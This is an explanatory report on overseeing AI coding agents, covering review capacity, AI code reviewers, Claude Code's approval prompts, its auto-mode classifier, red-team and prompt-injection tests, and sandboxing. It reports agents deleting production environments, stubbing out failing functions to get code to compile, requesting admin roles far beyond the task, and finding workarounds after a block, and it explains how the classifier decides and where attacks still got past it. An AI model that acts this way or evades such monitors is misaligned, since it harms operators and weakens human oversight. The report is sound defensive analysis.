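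Amazon's phrase "peer review for production access" could mean that a colleague approves only the access, such as an engineer's request to enter production for an hour to fix a stated problem. Under such a rule, a reviewer in December would have approved a repair to Cost Explorer without seeing any commands. The agent could then still have deleted the environment if the role allowed it. Amazon hasn't said whether its reviewers approve the access, the change or each command.

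A company can ensure that deletions in production can be reviewed first by removing the delete permission from engineers' everyday roles and giving it only to a release pipeline that applies approved changes. Each deletion then has to be proposed before it can happen, and an engineer, or an agent using an engineer's permissions, can't skip approval the way somebody did on 5 March. The drawback is that urgent repairs also have to go through the pipeline.

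The team that runs Kiro's own service uses an agent with narrower permissions to diagnose faults. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the agent investigates alarms with read-only access to AWS accounts. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can require approval for the rest. The team logs every step, and each claim the agent posts links to the query behind it.

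In one case an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the agent posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do next. Somarouthu is writing on the product's own website and picks a success, but the limit on access applies even when the agent is wrong. An agent with read-only credentials could not have deleted or repaired Cost Explorer's environment.

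## Reviewing generated code when output doubles

The review rules that Amazon adopted need people with time to read each change, as would the senior sign-off that it denies requiring. Coding agents write code faster, but people still read at the same speed, so reviewers have less time for each change. The most detailed evidence on the effects comes from a company that set out to double its output.

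### A company with a target of twice the pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company emailed its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of who used AI tools and when.

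Developers who took up AI early were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have wrongly attributed that difference to the tools. The researchers instead used a staggered difference-in-differences design. They measured how each developer's monthly output changed after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. The analysis covered the 564 developers with at least three active months, 113 of whom never adopted the tools.

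Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the baseline. AI's share of the rise is less certain. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level raised pull requests by a factor of 1.46. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% to 18%, with weak statistical support. Reviewers faced the extra pull requests regardless of the cause.

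| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Commented on by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Review also became slower for some changes. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. Among pull requests that received a commented review, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge before output rose, and more than about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through that kind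 of review. Late in the study, it began to let some through with an AI review and automatic approval.

The median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. These figures don't prove that reviewers were approving changes without reading them carefully, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

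### Dividing the hours

If a company's monthly review hours stay fixed while the number of pull requests grows by a factor of 2.09, the average review time per pull request falls to 1/2.09, or about 48%, of its former level. An average of half an hour would fall to about 14 minutes.

The assumption of fixed total hours probably didn't hold at this company. Its total volume of pull requests rose 3.1 times, partly because more developers were at work, and the number of people reviewing rose 1.5 times. If each reviewer spent as many hours as before, the time per pull request fell to 1.5/3.1 of its earlier level, which is again 48%. The two answers agree because the number of reviewers grew about as fast as the number of authors. He and colleagues measured waiting times, not hours of reading, so the 48% is an estimate. Review may have thinned more than it suggests, since the median pull request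 also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

Reviewers averaged three commented reviews a month both before and after the increase in output, as one would expect if each person could do only so much careful review. More of the additional changes went without careful review. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total roughly tripled, so the number without human review rose about ninefold.

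### Why a flat revert rate says little about security

The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it broke something) fell slightly at the company. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes more often. In the week after merging an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the store of a project's code), but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. Developers were more active overall, with no noticeable shift toward fixing bugs. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other downsides.

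That is a fair reading for bugs that stop something from working, but a security flaw often has no effect on ordinary users. If a page shows any customer's invoice to anyone who changes a number in the web address, every honest customer still sees the right invoice. Nobody has a reason to revert the change until someone discovers the flaw, which can take years. The last changes in the study were only days or weeks old when the study ended.

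Suppose 1,000 changes include 20 that break something and two that open a security hole. If the team reverts 15 of the breaking changes and neither of the insecure ones, the revert rate is 1.5%. If the number of insecure changes triples to six and the team still reverts none of them, the revert rate stays at 1.5%.

Developers also repair many bugs with a new change instead of a revert. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew about 2.6 times at the April 2026 level of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers sorted pull requests by title, so some of that difference may come from AI tools writing clearer titles. They also couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

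### Code written and software released

If people can't review twice as much code, the extra code may pile up before release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

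Pull requests rose to 2.5 times their earlier level, nearly as much as commits. Most of the shortfall in releases therefore arises after a developer has proposed a change. Review happens at that stage, but so does the work of testing the changes together, deciding which ones users want and preparing the release. A count of releases can also understate a team's output, because each release may contain more changes than before.

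Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which AI output at one stage needs human effort at the next. The central quantity is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, which they estimate at 0.25. With equal weights on the two inputs, chosen here for simplicity, output is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the AI's output and *H* is human effort. Starting from *A* = *H* = 1, doubling *A* raises *Y* by 21%. Raising *A* without limit increases *Y* by only 26%, because the human effort hasn't changed. The researchers obtained the 0.25 by fitting the model to the same shrinking gains, so it measures how strong the bottleneck would have to be and isn't separate evidence that people cause it.

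At the company that He and colleagues studied, review didn't hold back much output, since developers merged 85% of a far larger number of pull requests. The shortage of reviewers mostly meant that each change got less human attention. Faster review wouldn't necessarily have produced more useful software. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in the use of new applications in any of them.

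### Porting Bun in eleven days

Some changes are too large to read in full. Anthropic bought Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, in December 2025. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 Claude agents at a time ported 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. He works for Anthropic and was using one of its unreleased models, so he has an interest in the project looking good, though he also lists its faults.

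Reading code of that size takes about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks, at an assumed 400 lines an hour. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,520 hours to read at the same pace. Sumner would have needed 29 people reading eight hours a day to read them all during the 11-day port.

He read a lot of the code himself, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side, but relied mainly on other checks. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewing agents saw the changed code without the first agent's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that would have freed the same memory twice. The Rust compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through as a list of repairs.

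The main check was Bun's own test suite, which makes more than a million comparisons. The suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could run unchanged on the Rust version. Sumner merged the port only after the suite had passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were actually running. He had reason to be careful, because when he had asked for code that compiled, Claude had replaced some of the failing functions with stubs, placeholders that do none of the work.

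Sumner knows of 19 regressions, things that worked in the Zig version and failed in the Rust one. One came from a check that looks almost identical in the two languages. Zig runs the code inside an `assert` in every build, but the Rust compiler removes a `debug_assert!`, along with the code inside it, from the version that users receive. This check contained a step that Bun needed for updating web pages during development, so the feature worked in debug builds but broke for some users.

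The port suited this method unusually well because the old version defined the correct behaviour and the tests already existed. For a new feature, somebody first has to decide what the correct behaviour is. If the agent that writes the feature also writes its tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both.

### Flaws in generated code

Measured flaw rates for generated code vary widely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Wessling's finding that 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests and that newer or larger models did no better. It also cites Schreiber and Tippe, who reported at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 files from public repositories. Neither figure compares generated code with code written by people.

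*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) makes that comparison for five coding agents and finds no class of weakness more common in their pull requests overall than in human ones. Passwords and keys written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. But the rate for Claude Code was 3.3%, so the average is a poor guide to any one product. This weakness matters especially where agents work, because an agent that finds a credential may use it, as the one at PocketOS did.

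Even if agents write code as safe as people do, more code contains more flaws. If a company merges *n* changes, a share *p* of them are flawed and reviewers catch a share *c* of the flawed ones, then *n* × *p* × (1 − *c*) flawed changes get through. For example, if 2% of 1,000 changes are flawed and reviewers catch half of the flawed ones, 10 get through. With 2,090 changes and equally good review, 21 get through. If hurried reviewers catch only 35%, the number rises to 27.

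*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) examined 675 such pull requests and found a few recurring weaknesses, among them path traversal, which lets a request for one file reach others outside the permitted folder. Maintainers merged many of the flawed pull requests, and when they rejected one, it was often because of inactivity or missing tests rather than its security flaws.

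### How many flaws reviewers catch

Researchers have measured AI reviewers more thoroughly than human ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark built from past pull requests containing bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. The researchers did not tell the AI reviewers that the pull requests contained bugs. On open-source code, the best reviewer, built on Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments in 79.6% of cases where a human reviewer had caught it before merging, and in 64.2% of cases where people found it only after merging. Its overall rate was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier.

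Results were up to 25.5% worse on private company code, where recognising a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. The AI reviewers also did worse on large, mixed changes, and some were misled by inaccurate descriptions or comments in the code. The detection rate was much lower in another benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), where the strongest reviewer found only about a third of known defects. The rate evidently depends heavily on which defects and models the testers choose and on what they count as a detection.

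*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the vulnerability but explained it wrongly. Such a warning could still lead an attentive developer to the vulnerability, but it could also lead them to fix something else and assume the problem was solved.

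The four best models each found about three-quarters of the flaws. If their misses were independent, all four would miss about one flaw in 256 (0.25⁴), or roughly one in this test. But all eight models missed the same 23 flaws. Because the models tend to miss the same flaws, adding more AI reviewers helps much less than multiplying their error rates would imply. This also limits the confidence that Bun's two reviewers per change can provide, since both were Claude.

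Neither CRBugBench nor the security benchmark measures how often people catch flaws. The projects had merged all 265 vulnerable changes, so any human review had missed every flaw. This doesn't show that AI reviewers are better, because the collection excludes flaws that people caught before merging. Giving people an AI review doesn't necessarily help them find the worst bugs. Yang, He and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers with AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

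Many projects may have no human reviewer to assist. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. Most of the rest had reviews only from AI tools. In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, similar shares of each had a recorded human review, about 30% and 31%. But about a quarter of the human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check. A developer who watches an agent work and then merges the result leaves no review on record, so some of these changes had more oversight than the data shows.

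### Tests, risk levels and staged release

Tests run code on known inputs and compare the results with expected ones. They are easy to repeat on every change, which suits generated code, but they check only behaviour that someone thought to specify. Attackers look for inputs that nobody considered. Fuzzing, which runs the code on huge numbers of generated inputs, tries some of these. Sumner's team fuzzes all of Bun's parsers, the parts that read files and other structured text. After 100 billion runs, this had led to around 15 pull requests, few enough for people to review. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes, but it wouldn't detect a page that shows one customer's invoice to another unless somebody had specified that this was wrong.

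A company can also require careful human review only where a mistake would do the most harm, such as in code that handles logins, payments, permissions or deletion, and let an AI reviewer and tests handle the rest. Suppose reviewers have 50 hours a week for 209 pull requests, an average of 14 minutes each. If 42 of these are high-risk and get half an hour each, that leaves about ten minutes for each of the other 167. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

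Sorting by risk fails when a dangerous change looks routine. One of the 265 vulnerabilities was in Wasmtime, a program for running untrusted code safely. A change switched one function to a different numbering system for its tables, but an existing caller kept using the old one, so the program could access the wrong table. The flaw depended on code outside the change, which a rule based only on the change's size or file names can miss. An agent also should not set the risk level of its own change, just as it should not review it.

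In a staged release, a company gives an early version, called a canary, to a few users, watches for errors and then extends it to everyone. Staging limits the damage from a flawed change, as narrow credentials do for an agent's actions, but it doesn't make a flawed change less likely. Sumner merged the Rust version of Bun on 14 May, when he was not yet confident enough to release it. Claude Code began using it on 17 June. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found version 1.4.0 of Bun inside his copy of Claude Code when the latest release on GitHub was still 1.3.14. Claude Code is widely used, so this early stage was large, but Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. He also offered a canary version to volunteers.

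Staged release works best for failures that are frequent and visible. If a bug crashes one session in 10,000 and the first stage covers 5,000 sessions, the chance of seeing even one crash is only 39%. A security hole produces no errors until someone exploits it. Damage to data can also spread beyond the first users. If they share a database with everyone else, a faulty new version can delete other users' records, and withdrawing it stops further deletions but doesn't restore the records already lost.

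## Approving each action in Claude Code: people compared with a classifier

Code review doesn't cover the commands an agent runs while it works, so a person or a model has to judge each one before it runs. Claude Code originally left this to its user. In August 2026, Anthropic began giving most of these decisions to a second language model by default, partly because people in an experiment had approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

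### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read files without approval but needs it for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user sees the proposed command and can allow it, refuse it, or tell the program to stop asking about commands of that kind. Anthropic estimates that developers make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Most people read the prompts less carefully as the number grows, which security researchers call approval fatigue.

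*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research that predates AI agents. The research, from 2010 and 2012, found that people accept consent dialogs that look familiar, and that few of them read or understand the permission screens they see when installing software.

On 25 March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, reports a rate of 97%. When Claude presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them.

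A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts are for harmless commands. Suppose users ought to refuse one prompt in 1,000. A careful user would then approve 99.9% of prompts, and a user who never read them would approve 100%. Both figures are above the 97% that real users approve, so under this assumption real users must refuse many commands for reasons other than danger, perhaps because they want the job done differently. To tell careful users from careless ones, we need to know how often they approve dangerous commands.

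The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. If Anthropic calculated both figures the same way, the refusal rate fell by more than half in under five months. But Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands by August, and the people still answering prompts by hand may have been a different group, because an alternative had been available since March.

The comparison with plans is more suggestive, because the 39% rejection rate shows that users often refuse when Claude asks about something they can judge. It doesn't measure vigilance either, since users can reject a plan as a matter of taste. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, whereas most prompts show a raw command on a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval designs of several products and finds that this kind of prompt gives the user the least information.

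*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information; a few reports involved both. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

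Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Approving everything is therefore not good evidence of growing trust, since the user may be tired or in a hurry. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users auto-approved actions more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them seem to watch the work instead of approving each step.

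Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let Claude run some shell commands without asking. Some of these rules, such as one that allows any Python program, permit practically everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

### One dangerous command per session

To test people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. It told them that they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, the model that allows or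 blocks actions in place of the user.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Both blocked the same 137 commands. The classifier also blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and it allowed six that they had blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
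| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone and 13.6% for the person alone. Adding the person to the classifier would therefore have raised the share blocked by 0.6 percentage points, and somebody would have had to answer every prompt.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, much as AI code reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way in a combined system. Someone who saw only the few commands that a classifier flagged as doubtful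 might read them properly, but Anthropic didn't test that arrangement.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't state that the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least to begin with. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can explain only part of the failure.

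A gap this large among more than a thousand people can't be due to chance. A more serious concern is that the testers may not have behaved like developers at work. The environment was set up for the study and held none of their own code or data, so they lost nothing by approving a destructive command. They could also reasonably assume that the vendor had made the environment safe. A developer connected to a company's live database has more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

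The study also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused. A program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer.

### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier takes over most approvals. Anthropic launched the mode as a research preview in March 2026. In the launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company presented it as safer than switching the prompts off but still recommended running it in isolated environments. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. By December 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on all plans.

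Claude Code first checks the user's fixed rules. A rule that allows or denies a command normally determines whether it runs, although Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code. Claude Code then approves actions that only read, along with most edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later through version control. It sends other actions to the classifier, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and usually Claude Sonnet 5 by September.

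The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the filter and skip this slower second stage.

Anthropic illustrates the purpose of the second stage with a case from its incident log. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a git repository. Claude listed the branches on the shared server and wrote a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The fast filter should flag this command because it deletes things. The second stage then checks whether the user asked for this particular deletion. The classifier should block it because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

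The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's commands, apart from those that only look something up. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to allow a deletion. It also removes the results of the agent's commands, which keeps text planted in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. A separate check scans the results for planted instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

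If Claude tries to cancel job abc123, which the user never mentioned, a classifier that doesn't receive the explanations and results can't determine whether Claude found the ID in a list or made it up. But when Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on over-eager actions. Given only the commands, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for.

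The default rules tell the classifier to block production releases, database migrations, mass deletion in cloud storage, and Claude's approval of its own pull requests. They also cover deleting a database or similar resource that Claude didn't create in that session and the user didn't name. The PocketOS deletion and the one reported at Amazon were broadly of this kind, but they involved other companies' tools, so they don't show whether the classifier would have blocked them.

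One rule addresses the problem in the `$DATABASE_URL` example, where an approver sees a variable's name but not its value. If Claude tries to force-delete a folder whose path is stored in a variable, and the classifier can't work out the value, the classifier blocks the command. Claude then has to write out the actual path or get the user to name it.

After a block, Claude looks for another approach. This often saves time, but participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* sometimes saw it as overreach, because a person who refuses a command may object to its purpose and not just to the method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. An overnight job may have no user to ask. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end such a session. By September, Claude Code let Claude continue without the blocked action, so repeated blocks no longer guaranteed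 that anyone would look into them.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as by telling Claude not to release anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier considers such a limit while the message remains in the conversation, but the message can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. A written deny rule still applies after the conversation is shortened.

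Anthropic uses auto mode itself and describes three incidents in which auto mode prevented harm. In one, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. In another, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running containers) and delete AI training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

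### Error rates and a worked example

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the whole auto mode system. Among 10,000 real actions by Claude Code sessions at the company, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real over-eager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to send data out.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for the classifier to catch.

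In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to a forced push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. Anthropic reports that it tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

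To see what these rates mean together, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten are harmful, an assumed rate of one in 1,000. The example mixes datasets, because the false alarm rate comes from employees' everyday work and the miss rate comes from the 52 selected cases.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 9,990) | Harmful actions missed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 849 (8.5%) | 0.7 (6.6%) |
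| Both stages | 40 (0.4%) | 1.7 (17%) |

The second stage removes about 809 false alarms but lets through one more harmful action. With both stages, the classifier blocks about 48 actions, of which about eight are harmful. Harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that five in six blocks are false alarms, even though the classifier blocks only a very small share of harmless actions. A false alarm usually only makes the agent retry, while a missed action could delete a production database. The interval from 9% to 30% means that between one and three of the ten harmful actions would get through.

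A person who caught harmful commands at the testers' rate would miss between eight and nine of the ten. However, this comparison mixes in another dataset. The testers' commands were clearly dangerous, while over-eager actions can look like sensible problem-solving.

In the same article, Anthropic advised readers to judge the 17% against what they already did. It said auto mode was a substantial improvement for someone who had switched the prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action.

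### Requests with an unclear target

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests about running and maintaining software systems, written so that the user's aim was clear but the target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. It compared the classifier's decisions on 253 resulting actions with the correct ones.

Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. The classifier let through 70.3% of those that reached it, and also blocked 31.9% of the acceptable actions. Ji and colleagues stress that their results differ from Anthropic's 17% because the workload was different, and don't contradict it. They submitted the paper in April, before Anthropic changed the classifier's model and added many of the current rules, so the rates may be quite different now.

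A person also has the clearest advantage over the classifier on these requests. A developer who asks an agent to clear out old records knows which records they mean, while the classifier has to infer it from a few sentences. The paid testers had no projects of their own in the study, so their 13.6% doesn't reflect this advantage. Ji and colleagues didn't test people on the same actions, so how many a developer would catch is unknown.

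### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

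The result points in the same direction as the experiment, and here the users had real work at stake. But they chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was riskier. The sample also includes only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode produced ten sessions with serious harm, and the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in all. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, despite equal numbers of harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the counts needed to rule this out.

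"Manual" is also a loose description, because many users in that group had presumably written rules that allowed whole classes of commands. Some of the harmful actions may therefore have run without a prompt. This is still the right comparison for a company choosing a default setting, since it reflects how people use the tool, but it is a poor measure of what a person can catch when they read the command.

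The same caution applies to speed. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests, but developers who adopt new tools early often produce more to begin with, as He and colleagues found at the software company they studied. Some gain from auto mode is still plausible, because an agent that doesn't wait for approval can work overnight.

### Tests by outside firms

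In a two-week trial with Anthropic, the British AI safety organisation Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks Anthropic had not seen.

The stronger classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version had missed 12 attacks in 100, the stronger one would catch six of those but miss about two others, for a total of about eight missed. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure combines unseen attacks with ones that Apollo had shared, so it slightly overstates the improvement. Apollo designed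 the attacks to find failures, so neither percentage estimates how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar automatic review mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI had released a newer version of that mode by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

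The lack of successful attacks is weaker evidence for the classifier than it looks. With permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the three models named above, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The ten runs of each scenario aren't independent tests, either. With 72 scenarios, zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% on new scenarios of the same kind.

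Shortly before, Cat Wu of Anthropic had said at a public event that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Later evidence suggests that this was too optimistic. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that on 26 August the researcher Rehberger published a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four out of five runs, depending on the version. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, as Rehberger notes, but they show that a determined attacker can sometimes succeed.

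### What people should still approve

In its August announcement, Anthropic recommended that people still review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Although people caught little in the study, the advice makes sense if it means paying careful attention to a few important actions, which neither the testers nor most users of manual mode were doing. Users can set up such reviews with an "ask" rule, which makes Claude Code prompt for particular commands even in auto mode.

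*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports asking for approval less often. It models an approver who becomes less attentive with each request, and finds that sending them more actions can make the system less safe. The testers' figures can illustrate how this happens. Suppose 100 commands include four harmful ones, spread evenly, and the approver catches 17% of the harmful ones in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. On average, the approver stops 0.44 harmful commands if asked about all 100, and 0.51 if asked about only the 25 riskiest, assuming those include three of the four harmful ones.

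Both numbers are very low, so asking less often isn't enough by itself. The approver also needs to know what the command will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts could show whether the user can recover from an action. At PocketOS, a prompt that warned the company would be left with a three-month-old backup might have stopped even a tired person.

Someone also has to decide in advance which actions require an approval prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis by Michael and Roesner of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. They found that users often had to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an automated review they couldn't inspect. They also found that a permission set beforehand might not suit a later situation. An ask rule for the production database protects it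 only if the rule's author anticipated the kind of command that would delete it.

Independent critics have mostly accepted that the classifier is better than constant prompting, but have questioned how much anyone should rely on it. In March, Willison objected that AI-based protections are non-deterministic, so the same command may be allowed once and blocked another time. After reading the August results, Willison (2026) agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every few steps. He noted that it had still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection.

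He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm. This sandbox limits the damage when the classifier misses something. It also removes many of the approval prompts, because the user no longer has to judge commands that can't do damage outside the sandbox.

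## Restricting files and network: the Claude Code sandbox

Anthropic added a sandbox of this kind to Claude Code in October 2025. It limits which files the agent's shell commands can change and which internet addresses they can contact. The sandbox was still off by default a year later, according to Anthropic's documentation, and users turn it on by typing `/sandbox`. When it's on, Claude Code by default runs commands inside those limits without asking the user. The sandbox works on macOS, Linux and WSL2, a way of running Linux inside Windows. On Windows itself, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox.

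### How the operating system enforces the limits

To open a file, a program sends a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel normally checks whether the user's account may open that file. A sandbox adds another check for one program and everything that program starts. On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, a built-in framework that compares each request with a list of rules. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which starts a command with its own view of the computer's files, where the command can change only the permitted folders.

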